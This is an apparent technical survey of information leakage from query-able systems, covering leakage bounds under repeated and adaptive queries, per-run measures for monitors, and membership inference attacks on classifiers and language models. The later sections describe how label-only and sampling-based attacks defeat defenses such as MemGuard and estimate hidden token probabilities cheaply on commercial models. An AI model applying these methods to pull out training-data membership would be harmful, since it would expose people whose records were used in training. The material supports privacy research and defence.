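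The theorem therefore sorts the secrets into groups with identical rows. With enough observations the attacker can identify the right group almost surely, and the best guess is then the member of that group with the highest prior probability. The chance of success approaches the sum of these highest probabilities, one from each group. If there are m equally likely secrets in K groups, the limits are

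chance of a correct guess → K/m

min-entropy leakage → log2(K)

The two rows in the membership example differ with or without the half-time filter, so leakage from both systems approaches the full 1 bit as the number of queries grows. A filter that always replaces t with u makes the rows identical, which gives K = 1 and no leakage after any number of queries. Noise that leaves the rows different slows the attacker but does not lower the limit on leakage.

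In the earlier phone-number example, the system prints the four secret digits half the time and refuses otherwise. If it decides afresh each time, the chance of ten refusals in ten queries is 1 in 1,024, and the leakage approaches the full 13.3 bits with more queries. If the system instead never refuses but always blanks out the first two digits, all numbers with the same last two digits share a row, so the 10,000 possibilities form 100 groups. The leakage then stays at 6.6 bits after the first query, and the attacker's chance of success never exceeds 1 in 100.

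Boreale and colleagues apply the theorem to a device that decrypts messages with a secret 1,024-bit key while an eavesdropper times how long it takes on random messages. If the running time depends only on how many of the key's bits are 1, which they consider a reasonable assumption, the keys form at most 1,025 groups. The eavesdropper can then learn no more than about 10 bits of min-entropy, even from unlimited timings. They also analyze Crowds, a network that hides who sent a message by passing it among its members at random. In this example, every possible sender has a different row, so the eavesdropper's chance of error falls toward zero as a sender repeats the protocol. The paper's bound puts that chance below 1% after 1,000 repetitions. Crowds normally prevents such repetition for this reason.

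Being slowed down can still matter a great deal. The attacker's chance of error falls roughly as 2^(−nC), where C is the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily repeated samples distinguish two distributions P and Q:

C = −log2 of the minimum, over λ between 0 and 1, of [ sum over y of P(y)^λ Q(y)^(1−λ) ]

If several rows differ, the closest pair determines the rate. Taylor and colleagues extend results of this kind to a broad family of measures, including min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage, and show that g-leakage converges at least as fast. In the running example, C is 0.245 bits per query for the unfiltered system and 0.094 for the filtered one. The attacker therefore needs about 2.6 times as many queries to reach the same confidence when the filter is on, so 52 filtered queries match 20 unfiltered ones.

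A filter that brings the rows much closer together is far more effective. If it reduced the two rates to 0.051 and 0.05, the attacker would need about 490,000 queries to be right 94.5% of the time. The limit would still be 1 bit, but a cap on queries could keep most attackers well short of it.

### Choosing the next query

A real attacker can choose among many prompts rather than repeat one query. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, model this by giving each available query its own channel. The attacker knows the prior and all the channels, and a strategy specifies the next query for every sequence of answers so far. Given the secret, the answers are independent of one another.

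One of their examples shows how much adaptivity can help. Someone hides a secret bit in one of N envelopes and puts a note with that envelope's number in each of the others. An adaptive attacker opens any envelope, reads the note, and then opens the right one, so two envelopes always suffice. An attacker who has to choose the envelopes in advance must open nearly all of them to be confident of finding the bit. With 1,000 envelopes and two choices, this attacker guesses the bit correctly only 50.1% of the time.

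A chatbot's answers can also help someone choose the next prompt. If one answer reveals the title of a memorized document, the next prompt can ask for its contents. Ben can do the same with the unfiltered model, so the inequality between the two systems still holds.

The best strategy has a recursive description known as a Bellman equation. Let W_n(π) be the best chance of success for an attacker with belief π and n queries left. With no queries left, the attacker names the likeliest secret:

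W_0(π) = max over x of π(x)

With n queries left, the attacker picks the query q that gives the best average position afterwards:

W_n(π) = max over q of ( sum over y of P(y | q,π) × W_(n−1)(π updated on q and y) )

Here P(y | q,π) is the probability of answer y to query q under the attacker's current belief. Boreale and Pampaloni write the equation for reductions in uncertainty, where the value of a query is its immediate gain plus the expected gain from the queries that follow. Their theory requires a concave measure of uncertainty. Min-entropy is not concave, so they use the probability of error. The strategy that minimizes this probability also maximizes min-entropy leakage.

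Opening the first of the 1,000 envelopes raises the immediate chance of success from 50% to only 50.05%, but it makes the second one decisive. A tester who measured each query's leakage separately and dismissed small leaks would miss the attack.

The analyst solves the equation backwards, first finding the best last query for every belief the attacker might then hold, then using those results to choose the query before it, and so on back to the first. Boreale and Pampaloni bound the number of beliefs to consider by (number of queries available × number of possible answers)^(n+1), where n is the number of rounds. With just 50 prompts, 10 possible answers and 20 rounds, the bound is about 5 × 10^56.

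Adaptivity does not always bring much advantage. In another of Boreale and Pampaloni's examples, an attacker wants to find a patient's entry in a table of ten hospital records and may ask for two of three details about the patient: ZIP code, age and discharge date. One adaptive strategy, which they use as an illustration and do not present as optimal, identifies the right entry 6 times in 10. Always asking for ZIP code and age identifies it 8 times in 10. No strategy can do better on this table, because two pairs of patients match on all three details.

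They also prove a general limit on the advantage of adapting. If an adaptive strategy sends at most l queries, drawn from h different ones, a fixed list that includes each of the h queries l times leaks at least as much. Any run of the adaptive strategy uses each query at most l times, and the order of independent answers doesn't affect the attacker's final belief, so the fixed list yields every answer the adaptive attacker could have collected. If the system always gives the same answer to the same query, the list needs each query only once. With unlimited queries, adaptive and non-adaptive attackers reach the same maximum leakage.

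This result is useful to a tester with a list of 50 prompts, because any adaptive attack that uses 20 queries from the list leaks no more than a fixed battery of 1,000 queries, which the tester can run without planning a strategy. It is of very little use when someone can type freely into a chatbot, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts. A particular strategy may use only a fraction of them, but one that copies words from each answer into the next prompt could need a different prompt for almost every answer. Chatbot answers also usually depend on earlier turns, so the independence assumption holds only if each query includes the whole conversation so far, which makes the number of possible queries even larger.

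Even finding one leaky prompt can be intractable. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that, for systems described by compact logical formulas, deciding whether any single query leaks anything is NP-hard. They construct a system that displays a secret bit if the query satisfies a given formula, and displays 0 otherwise. This system can leak exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and deciding satisfiability is a standard NP-hard problem. Unless P equals NP, there is therefore no efficient general test for such systems. This is a worst-case result, and many real leaks are easy to find.

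The limit theorem also applies to many prompts, but the condition for safety is stricter. Two secrets remain indistinguishable only if their rows are identical for every query the attacker can send. A filter that makes the rows identical for one prompt but leaves a small difference for another does not lower the limit.

### Adding up leakage query by query

A developer who can't calculate the attacker's best strategy may still be able to limit what each query leaks. If leakage is measured as maximal leakage, which already assumes the worst prior, these limits can be added to bound the total. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019) show in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* that if the first answer leaks at most k1 bits, and the second leaks at most k2 bits whatever the first answer was, the two together leak at most k1 + k2 bits. The same rule holds for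 any number of queries, even when each query depends on all the earlier answers.

The proof, which *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) sets out in full, relies on the fact that maximal leakage is the logarithm of a sum of column maxima. Let C1(x,y) be the probability of the first answer y, and C2(x,z | y) the probability that the second answer is z after y. The largest value of a product is at most the product of the largest values, so

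sum over y and z of [ max over x of C1(x,y) C2(x,z | y) ] ≤ sum over y of [ max over x of C1(x,y) ] × [ sum over z of max over x of C2(x,z | y) ]

The last bracket is at most 2^k2 for every y, and the remaining sum is at most 2^k1. The total is therefore at most 2^(k1+k2), and taking logarithms gives the rule.

The bound is exact for some systems. The earlier yes-or-no service leaks at most 1 bit per query, so ten queries can raise the chance of guessing the four-digit secret from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1,024 in 10,000. If the service answers truthfully, an attacker can reach this figure by numbering the possible secrets and asking for the last ten binary digits of the secret's number. Asking for all fourteen digits reveals the secret.

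The bound soon becomes useless when answers are noisy. The filtered membership system leaks 0.322 bits per query, so the bound allows 6.4 bits after 20 queries, although the secret contains only 1 bit. Even after three queries, it allows an attacker accuracy of up to 97.7%, while the true figure is 75.7%. Wu, Wagner and colleagues call the additive bound "weak" for observations that are independent given the secret.

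A secret with only two values permits a sharper bound. Issa and Wagner, in *An Adaptive Composition Theorem for Maximal Leakage for Binary Inputs*, study this case with an attacker who chooses each action after seeing earlier observations. A standard technique called coupling gives one such bound. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the "in" and "out" rows for any query after any history. One can then simulate the two cases side by side so that, as long as their answers have agreed so far, the next answers also agree with probability at least 1 − d. The complete records agree with probability at least (1 − d)^n, and an attacker can learn nothing from records that agree. At even odds, therefore,

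chance of a correct guess ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^n / 2

In the running example d is 0.25, so the bound is 78.9% after three queries and 99.8% after 20, while the true figures are 75.7% and 94.5%. No tighter bound holds for every system with d = 0.25, because a system that reveals with certainty in a quarter of its answers whether t was in the training data, and reveals nothing in the rest, reaches this bound exactly.

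Both bounds require a limit that holds for every prompt and every history. A developer can guarantee such a limit by allowing only a few possible displays, as the yes-or-no service does, or by adding calibrated noise, as differential privacy does. Testing a chatbot on a sample of prompts does not guarantee it, because an untested prompt may leak far more.

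## Judging a single run by what the attacker then believes

The guarantees above mostly concern averages over the outputs a system might produce. An average helps a developer decide whether to release a system. But a monitor, a program that follows a session and determines whether it can continue, requires a measure of what the attacker has learned from the output that actually appeared. Run-conditioned analysis measures the leakage from that output alone, which is called dynamic leakage in the literature.

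The two kinds of figure can differ widely. The earlier phone-number system, which prints the four secret digits half the time and otherwise refuses, has a min-entropy leakage of 12.3 bits, but a session in which the digits appear leaks all 13.3 bits, and one that ends in a refusal leaks nothing.

*On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (Chu, Hashimoto and Seki, 2019) discusses a more extreme program, whose secret is a 32-bit number. The program prints the secret plus 8 if the secret is below 16, and prints 8 otherwise. Any output from 9 to 23 reveals the secret completely, while an output of 8 leaves more than four billion possibilities. If all secrets are equally likely, the mutual information is about a ten-millionth of a bit and the min-entropy leakage is 4 bits. A monitor could not tell from either figure that a user who sees 15 knows the secret.

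### How the obvious measure fails

The simplest run-conditioned measure compares the attacker's best chance of a correct guess before the output with the best chance after it:

leakage of output y = log2 [ max over x of P(x | y) / max over x of π(x) ]

Bielova, in *Dynamic Leakage*, tests this measure on a small program with three possible secrets, whose prior probabilities are 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The program prints "a" for the most likely secret and "b" for the other two. After seeing "b", the attacker rules out the most likely secret and considers the other two equally probable. The attacker's best chance of guessing correctly falls from 7/8 to 1/2, so the measure gives −0.81 bits. Shannon's measure gives about −0.33 bits, because the attacker's uncertainty rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. Negative leakage would mean that the attacker lost information, even though the output ruled out the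 secret that the attacker thought most likely.

A second program has two secrets with prior probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. It prints "a" with probability 0.81 for the less likely secret and 0.09 for the more likely one. After the attacker sees "a", the two probabilities swap to 3/4 and 1/4. The attacker's best guess changes, but both measures give a leakage of exactly zero because they depend only on how concentrated the probabilities are. Bielova concludes that none of the existing definitions suits a monitor, which often has to judge a single execution because languages such as JavaScript are hard to analyze in advance.

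### A run in which the filter helps the attacker

The obvious measure can also lead to the wrong conclusion about a filter. Soares and colleagues describe a health database that answers YES or NO when asked whether it contains a case of some disease. A privacy mechanism reports the true answer with probability 2/3 and the opposite answer otherwise. Engineers then add a filter that changes YES to NO half the time and never changes NO. Suppose one attacker sees the mechanism's raw output, another sees only the filtered output, and both initially consider the two answers equally likely.

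Suppose the true answer is NO, the mechanism outputs YES, and the filter changes that output to NO. The raw attacker is 2/3 sure of YES and guesses wrong. The filtered attacker is 5/9 sure of NO and guesses right. Yet the obvious measure of danger in this run, the attacker's confidence in the guess, falls from 2/3 to 5/9 with the filter.

The data-processing inequality still holds on average. The attacker guesses correctly 2/3 of the time from the raw output and 7/12 of the time from the filtered output. The two guesses differ only when the filter changes the output, which happens in three runs out of twelve. In two of those runs the truth is YES and the filter makes a correct guess wrong, while in the third the truth is NO and the filter makes a wrong guess correct. The net loss is one correct guess in every twelve runs, which is the difference between 2/3 and 7/12.

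The filter raises the attacker's success rate from 2/3 to 5/6 when the true answer is NO, because it makes the system display NO more often, and lowers the rate from 2/3 to 1/3 when the true answer is YES. An engineer who tested only databases where the true answer is NO would therefore find that the filter made attacks more successful. A membership test that uses only members, or only non-members, can mislead in the same way.

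### Belief and baseline

Soares and colleagues trace the failures to a single distribution doing two jobs. In the obvious measure, the attacker's probabilities determine the guess and also determine how good the guess is. Their replacement separates the two. The belief, q, is the distribution the attacker uses to choose a guess. The baseline, p, is the distribution against which the analyst scores that guess. For an attacker who has one guess,

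V(p ‖ q) = p(the likeliest secret according to q)

If several secrets tie for most likely, the attacker picks one of them at random. For other goals, the attacker takes the action with the highest expected gain under q, and the analyst computes that action's expected gain under p.

To measure the leakage of an output y, the analyst uses the posterior after y, written p_y, as the baseline. The leakage is the score of the attacker's new guess minus the score of the old one:

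leakage of output y = V(p_y ‖ p_y) − V(p_y ‖ π)

This leakage is a difference, whereas min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of a ratio, so their values are not directly comparable. In Bielova's first program, the attacker's original guess has no chance of being right once "b" appears, while the new guess has a chance of 1/2, so the leakage is 1/2. A ratio would require dividing by zero here. Scoring the attacker's whole distribution with Shannon's measure instead gives 4 bits of uncertainty before the update and 1 bit after, so the leakage is 3 bits. Soares and colleagues prove that the Shannon version always equals the relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the posterior from the prior, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

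The new definition agrees with the averaged theory. Averaging V(p_y ‖ p_y) over all outputs gives the ordinary posterior vulnerability, and averaging V(p_y ‖ π) gives the prior vulnerability. In Bielova's program, the original guess scores 1 after "a", which appears 7/8 of the time, and 0 after "b", so its average score is 7/8, the same as before the program ran. The prior's double role therefore causes problems only when the analyst considers a single run.

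The one-guess version can miss an increase in the attacker's confidence, which matters for monitoring. When the program prints "a", the attacker goes from being 87.5% sure of the secret to being certain. The one-guess version gives zero leakage because the attacker's best guess hasn't changed, while the Shannon version gives 0.19 bits. A monitor that must detect when an attacker confirms a suspicion needs a score that accounts for the attacker's confidence, such as Shannon's or a gain function that penalizes wrong guesses.

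### What an analyst can see and the attacker cannot

With this definition, two familiar properties hold in each run. Single-step monotonicity states that leakage is never negative if the baseline is the attacker's own posterior. The single-step data-processing inequality concerns a raw answer y and a filtered output z that the filter could have produced from it:

V(p_y ‖ p_z) ≤ V(p_y ‖ p_y)

Both hold because a guess that is best under p_y scores at least as high under p_y as any other guess.

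That fact is true of any two distributions, so the inequality alone doesn't establish which attacker knows more. In the health example, the raw attacker's guess of YES scores 4/9 against the filtered attacker's posterior, while the filtered attacker's own guess scores 5/9. An analyst who used that posterior as the baseline would wrongly conclude that the filtered attacker was better informed. Soares and colleagues therefore require the analyst to establish separately which attacker knows more, by checking that one system's output is a processed version of the other's.

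The run in which the truth is NO, the mechanism outputs YES and the filter displays NO gives different results under different baselines.

| How the analyst scores the guesses | Raw attacker, who guesses YES | Filtered attacker, who guesses NO |
|---|---|---|
| Each guess against that attacker's own posterior | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Both against the raw attacker's posterior | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Both against the truth, which only the analyst knows | 0 | 1 |

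The middle row satisfies the single-step inequality. The inequality fails in the last row, which Soares and colleagues call a multi-step analysis. There the analyst has fixed both the true answer and the mechanism's output, but neither attacker can see the true answer.

A multi-step result does not refute a single-step one, because they measure different things. The single-step analysis averages over every truth that could have led the mechanism to output YES. That truth is NO a third of the time, when the filtered attacker's guess scores 1, and YES the rest of the time, when the guess scores 0. The weighted average is 1/3, the figure in the middle row. The multi-step analysis looks at only one of these cases, so Soares and colleagues consider the two results not comparable.

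Multi-step leakage can also be negative. Their example is a doctor who thinks a patient has a 90% chance of one disease and a 5% chance of each of two others. A test that is wrong 1% of the time comes back negative for the first disease. The doctor now gives the first disease a probability of 1/12 and each of the others 11/24, and switches the diagnosis to one of those two. From the doctor's point of view, the leakage is 11/24 − 1/12, or 3/8. But if the patient does have the first disease, the doctor has replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, and an analyst who knows this calculates a leakage of −1.

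Soares and colleagues interpret negative leakage as an improvement in privacy, because the attacker has lost an opportunity. They also point out that the attacker is still right to update, since the attacker can't tell the misleading run from the others. Their interpretation is reasonable for a completed run, but it gives a developer no reason to expect the next run to mislead the attacker too.

### A limit that holds in every run

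The obvious measure can also make a useful filter look harmful. Soares and colleagues consider a file that lists the places two people visited, without their names. One person went to A and B, and the other only to A. Before publication, a filter changes each entry to the other place with probability 1/4. The published file happens to show one person with two visits to A and the other with one visit to B. The attackers want to know who went where. They know that one of the people is Alex, that Alex visited A, and that the original file contained two visits to A and one to B.

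An attacker who sees the unfiltered file is 2/3 sure that Alex is the person with the single visit. An attacker who sees the published, filtered file is 6/7 sure that Alex made both visits to A, but this is wrong, because the unfiltered file shows that nobody went to A twice. If we measure danger by the attacker's confidence, the filter has raised it from 2/3 to 6/7. If we instead score each guess by its probability given the unfiltered file, the guess from the unfiltered file scores 2/3 and the guess from the published file scores 0.

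Although a filtered output can make an attacker more confident than the actual raw answer would have, there is a limit. It follows from the earlier point that, with an output-only filter, the posterior after a displayed output z is a weighted average of the posteriors after the raw answers y behind it:

P(x | z) = sum over y of P(y | z) P(x | y)

The attacker's best chance of a correct guess is the largest of these probabilities. Each P(x | y) is at most the attacker's best chance after y, so

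max over x of P(x | z) ≤ sum over y of P(y | z) × [ max over x of P(x | y) ]

The right-hand side can't exceed the attacker's best chance after the most revealing of those answers. The same argument works for any gain function, with the attacker's best expected gain in place of the best chance.

The published file could have come from a different unfiltered file, in which one person really did visit A twice. Anyone who saw that file would have been certain that this person was Alex, because the other person never visited A. Given the published file and the attackers' other knowledge, that file has probability 6/7 and the actual unfiltered file has probability 1/7. The filtered attacker's confidence is above the 2/3 that the actual file would have given, but below the certainty that the other file would have given.

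If no raw answer can make an attacker more than 80% sure of a secret, no output from an output-only filter can either. But in a particular session, the filtered output might leave the attacker 80% sure even if the raw answer would have left them only 60% sure.

### Pointwise maximal leakage

A monitor may not know what the attacker wants to learn. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, deal with this by finding the secret whose probability the output has increased by the largest factor:

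pointwise maximal leakage of y = log2 [ max over x of P(x | y) / π(x) ]

They prove that this is the most output y can leak under any non-negative gain function, and also the most it can leak to an attacker guessing any function of the secret, including a randomized one. Averaging the factor inside the logarithm over all outputs and then taking the logarithm gives ordinary maximal leakage.

The measure is never negative because the posterior probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot all be smaller than the prior ones. In Bielova's first program, output "b" raises the probability of each remaining secret from 1/16 to 1/2, so its pointwise maximal leakage is 3 bits. Output "a" leaks 0.19 bits. In Bielova's second program, output "a" triples the probability of the less likely secret, so it leaks 1.58 bits, although the simpler measures give zero.

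Saeidian and colleagues also prove a post-processing property for pointwise maximal leakage. By this measure, a filtered output leaks at most as much as the raw answer that leaks the most. As with the attacker's confidence, the displayed output in a given run may still leak more than the raw answer it came from. A developer who can guarantee that every raw answer leaks at most 1 bit can therefore add any output-only filter without breaking the guarantee.

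A guarantee that holds only with high probability is less robust. Saeidian and colleagues construct a system with four equally likely secrets and four outputs. Two of the outputs reveal the secret completely, leaking 2 bits each, but together they appear in only one run out of six. The other two leak 0.263 bits each, so the developer can promise leakage of at most 0.263 bits with probability 5/6. A filter then merges each revealing output with one of the others, leaving two displays that each leak 0.415 bits, so every run now exceeds the promised limit.

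| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Largest leakage in any run | 2 bits | 0.415 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 0.737 bits | 0.415 bits |
| Share of runs that leak more than 0.263 bits | 1/6 | all |

The filter has improved both the worst case and the average but broken the developer's promise in every run. Saeidian and colleagues therefore propose a stronger guarantee, event maximal leakage. It requires that, after any post-processing, every output whose probability meets a chosen threshold leaks no more than the limit. Further filtering can't break this guarantee because the definition already covers it.

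The most useful property of pointwise maximal leakage for monitoring a whole session is that the leakage of two answers together is at most the leakage of the first plus the leakage of the second given the first. After each answer, a monitor can update the attacker's probabilities, use them to calculate the leakage of the next answer, and add it to a running total. The total may overstate the leakage of the session but never understates it. The monitor has to recalculate at every step, because what an attacker already knows can increase or decrease the leakage of the next answer.

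Unlike maximal leakage, pointwise maximal leakage depends on the prior. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* that meaningful guarantees still require assumptions only about the distribution that generated the data, not about each attacker's beliefs. This weaker requirement is still demanding for a language model, because a monitor could only estimate the model's posteriors.

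### Measuring accuracy against the true secret

An older approach, belief tracking, compares the attacker's beliefs with the true secret. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider introduce it in *Belief in Information Flow* with the example of a password checker. The possible passwords are A, B and C, and the real one is C. An attacker with a usually reliable informant gives A a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. The attacker tries A, the checker rejects it, and the attacker now considers B and C equally likely. The attacker's uncertainty has risen by 0.84 bits, so an analyst using a traditional measure would conclude that nothing leaked. But the probability the attacker gives to the true password has risen from 1% to 50%.

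Belief tracking measures this gain in accuracy. If the true secret is x and the output is y, the flow of information is

flow = log2 [ P(x | y) / π(x) ]

The flow here is log2(50), or 5.64 bits. This is more than the two bits needed to store the password because the attacker's initial belief was so wrong. Pointwise maximal leakage differs only in that it takes the largest flow over all possible secrets instead of the flow for the true one.

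The flow can be negative, because a random output can mislead the attacker. Clarkson and colleagues consider a faulty checker that reverses its answer 10% of the time, which is equivalent to adding an output-only filter to the working checker. For the attacker who wrongly tries A, the expected flow falls from 5.64 bits to about 2.3. In the runs where the fault makes the checker accept A, the attacker loses more than 3 bits of accuracy. In Bielova's second program, the same output "a" gives a flow of +1.58 bits if the less likely secret is the true one and −1.58 bits if it is not.

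Soares and colleagues show that belief tracking is a special case of their multi-step analysis, with the baseline placed entirely on the true secret. A filter can't increase the expected flow for any secret, even if the attacker starts with mistaken beliefs, although it did increase the chance of a correct guess when the true health answer was NO. For a fixed secret, the flow averaged over outputs is the relative entropy between the distribution of outputs the system produces for that secret and the distribution the attacker expected. A filter processes both distributions in the same way, so the data-processing inequality for relative entropy applies.

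In the health example, when the true answer is NO, the filter lowers the expected flow from 0.082 to 0.029 bits but raises the chance of a correct guess from 67% to 83%. With the filter, the attacker is right more often but less confident. Whether the filter breaks an inequality for a fixed secret depends on how the analyst scores the attacker.

Flows also add up exactly over a session. If the attacker tries B after A and the checker rejects it too, the second rejection adds 1 bit, for a total of 6.64 bits. This is log2(100), the flow from an initial belief of 1% in C to certainty.

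Belief tracking is better suited to reviewing a session afterwards than to controlling it, because a live monitor would need to know the secret to calculate the flow. Chu and colleagues argue that a measure of a single run's leakage should not depend on the actual secret, because a controller that reacts to a secret-dependent measure may open a new channel to the attacker. They propose measures such as −log2 of the output's probability, which in their program is 32 bits for the output 15 and almost zero for the output 8. For deterministic programs, this measure equals both the flow and the pointwise maximal leakage.

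### A lucky next query

In an adaptive attack, a misleading answer can affect the next query as well as the final guess. Suppose a model has memorized a password from one of two equally likely documents, A or B. The service lets a user ask once which document contains the password, and then request the text of one document. The model names the right document with probability 2/3. A filter changes the answer "B" to "A" half the time and does not change the document text.

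The attacker's best strategy is to request whichever document the service names. This gets the password 2/3 of the time without the filter and 7/12 of the time with it. But in some sessions the password is in A, the model wrongly answers "B", and the filter changes this to "A". An attacker who sees the filtered answer then requests A and gets the password, while one who saw the raw answer would have requested B and missed it.

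An investigator who reviewed such a session and knew the raw answer and the password's location would correctly conclude that the attack would have failed without the filter. Removing the filter for that reason would be a mistake, because it sends the attacker to the right document instead of the wrong one in a twelfth of sessions and does the opposite in a sixth. Attackers can't exploit the sessions in which the filter helps them, because they can't tell them from the ones in which it hurts them until the document arrives.

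## Hiding confidence scores from membership inference

Many membership attacks rely on the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, because models tend to be more confident about records from their training data. A developer can respond by distorting these probabilities or by showing only the answer. Either measure is an output-only filter if it does not use the training data, so on average it cannot help an attacker who sends the same queries. The inequality does not determine how much the filter hinders the attacker. Early tests on classifiers suggested that these measures stopped membership inference entirely, but later attacks showed that most of the leak remained.

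### Crafted noise

A classifier assigns each input one of several labels. For example, a hospital's classifier might predict which procedure a patient underwent. Many classifiers return a score vector, which gives a probability for every label, and predict the label with the highest score. The usual membership attack trains a second classifier to distinguish the score vectors of members, the inputs in the training set, from those of non-members. To get examples, the attacker trains a stand-in model on similar data and records its scores for inputs inside and outside that model's training set.

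Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can mislead a classifier, and Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, turned this weakness against the attacker. The defender trains a membership classifier of its own. For each score vector, MemGuard looks for the smallest change that makes this classifier put the chance of membership at 0.5 without changing the predicted label. It then applies the change with probability

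p = min(ε/d, 1)

Here d is the sum of the absolute changes to the scores, and ε is the largest average d the developer will tolerate. MemGuard never changes the predicted label, because in fields such as finance and healthcare, changing even 1% of labels may be unacceptable.

If MemGuard made a new random choice for each query, an attacker could repeat the query until both the true and altered confidence vectors appeared, then use their frequencies to work out which was which. MemGuard therefore derives the choice from the input, so the same query always returns the same vector. A single coin flip gave the same protection in the earlier example of repeated queries.

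Jia and colleagues tested the defense on records of places people visited, Texas hospital records and images of tissue samples. Without it, the best attack was right 81.1% of the time on the location data, 74.0% on the hospital records and 63.3% on the tissue images. With an average distortion of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 2, the accuracy of every attack on the location data fell to 50%, the same as guessing. A distortion of about 0.7 had the same effect on the tissue images.

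In these experiments the defender trained its membership classifier on the scores of training records, so MemGuard was not strictly an output-only filter. This does not affect the attacks that defeated it, because they used only the labels, which MemGuard left unaltered.

### What the label still reveals

Anyone who sees MemGuard's output can discard everything except the predicted label, which is a form of post-processing. By the data-processing inequality, the noise MemGuard adds to the confidence scores therefore cannot reduce leakage below that of a system that displays only labels.

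For these classifiers, the labels alone leaked a lot. A classifier is usually right more often on its training records than on new ones. An attacker who knows a record's true label can therefore guess "in" if the classifier gets it right and "out" otherwise. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this guess is correct with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) use the name "gap attack" for guessing that a record was in the training set whenever the classifier labels it correctly. Jia and colleagues' location classifier was right on 100% of training records and 60.3% of others, so the gap attack would succeed about 69.8% of the time. It would succeed 74.2% of the time on the hospital records and 63.5% on the tissue images, slightly more often than the best attack Jia and colleagues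 ran on either classifier, even without the defense. The 50% success rates under MemGuard therefore resulted from weak attacks.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the gap attack as a routine check. If an attack based on scores does much worse than the gap attack, it is not using the label, so its poor performance is not evidence that the defense works.

### Recovering the score from altered copies

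An attacker can learn more from labels by asking about altered copies of a record. The reason is easiest to see for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two labels. It multiplies the record's features x by weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a probability with a fixed increasing function σ:

confidence = σ(w·x + b)

The distance from the record to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, is

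distance = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(confidence)/‖w‖

An attacker who learns how much a record must change before its label flips therefore knows the hidden confidence, up to a constant factor. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected roughly the same relationship in neural networks. Their simplest attack adds random noise to a record many times and counts how often the classifier still gives the correct label. The higher the count, the more likely the record is to be a member. They used a stand-in model to choose the amount of noise and the count above which a record is classed as a member.

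The table gives the percentage of correct guesses on three datasets. The last column is the same with and without MemGuard.

| Data | Gap attack | Score attack, no defense | Score attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Purchases | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Locations | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |

The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record. On a fourth dataset it did no better than the gap attack, at 58.7%, but the attack that used scores did little better there either. On small photographs, a more careful search for the decision boundary matched the score attack with about 2,500 queries per image, costing roughly 25 cents. Fewer than 100 queries were enough to beat the gap attack by four percentage points.

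The choice of queries mattered as well as their number. Developers often train image classifiers on shifted copies of each picture so that the classifiers generalize better. In one experiment, training on shifted copies raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and made the score attack less successful. But an attack that queried the same shifted copies became more successful, because the classifier had learned those copies too.

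These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality. The early tests showed only that MemGuard defeated certain attacks, most of them trained on undistorted scores. Jia and colleagues did try two attacks adapted to the defense, one trained on noisy vectors and one that rounded each score to one decimal place, but both still relied on the scores. Better-designed attacks can succeed even when they use the distorted scores. According to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), Song and Mittal tested MemGuard with attacks based on simple statistics of the output and found the defended models still vulnerable.

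The label-only attack also used far more queries than the score attack. On the purchase data, 10,000 labels revealed slightly more about membership than a single score vector did. The inequality applies when those labels are compared with the 10,000 score vectors for the same altered copies.

Hiding scores still makes attacks take more effort and may protect some records. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and identify few members when false alarms must be rare.

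### Estimating probabilities from text

Many commercial language models return text without the full set of probabilities behind it. Most membership attacks need those probabilities. The simplest attack calculates the perplexity of a candidate text, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and guesses that the text was in the training data if the perplexity is low.

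An attacker can estimate a hidden probability by sampling. Given the opening of a text, the attacker asks for the next token n times and counts how often the true one appears. If its probability is p, the standard error of this estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.3 and 100 samples, the error is about 0.046. More samples reduce it by averaging out the randomness, as with the repeated queries discussed earlier.

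Estimating token probabilities by repeated sampling works poorly for unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.001 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples, and one successful attack, Min-K%, relies on a text's least likely tokens. Waiting for an exact copy of a long passage is even less practical. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.5, the model produces the whole passage about once in 10^15 attempts. Two attacks published in 2025 avoid these problems by giving partial credit to outputs that nearly match the text.

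He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, measure how close each generated token is in meaning to the true one. If a model continues "We all" with "like", it probably also gives "love" a fairly high probability. The attacker converts closeness into an estimated probability with a formula fitted on GPT-2 XL, an older model whose probabilities are public:

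log probability ≈ slope × similarity + intercept

The fitted slope was between 3.47 and 3.83 on four quite different models, which helps explain why a formula from one model works on another. The attack repeats the estimate for every token in the text, supplying the true text up to that point each time so that early mistakes do not carry over. Combining the estimates gives an approximate perplexity.

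In the main experiments the models always chose the most likely token, so repeating a query would have returned the same answer. The attacker instead gained information by asking a different question at each position. Halving the number of queries lowered the attack's score only slightly. With half the queries, an attack on a 128-token text costs about $0.003 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

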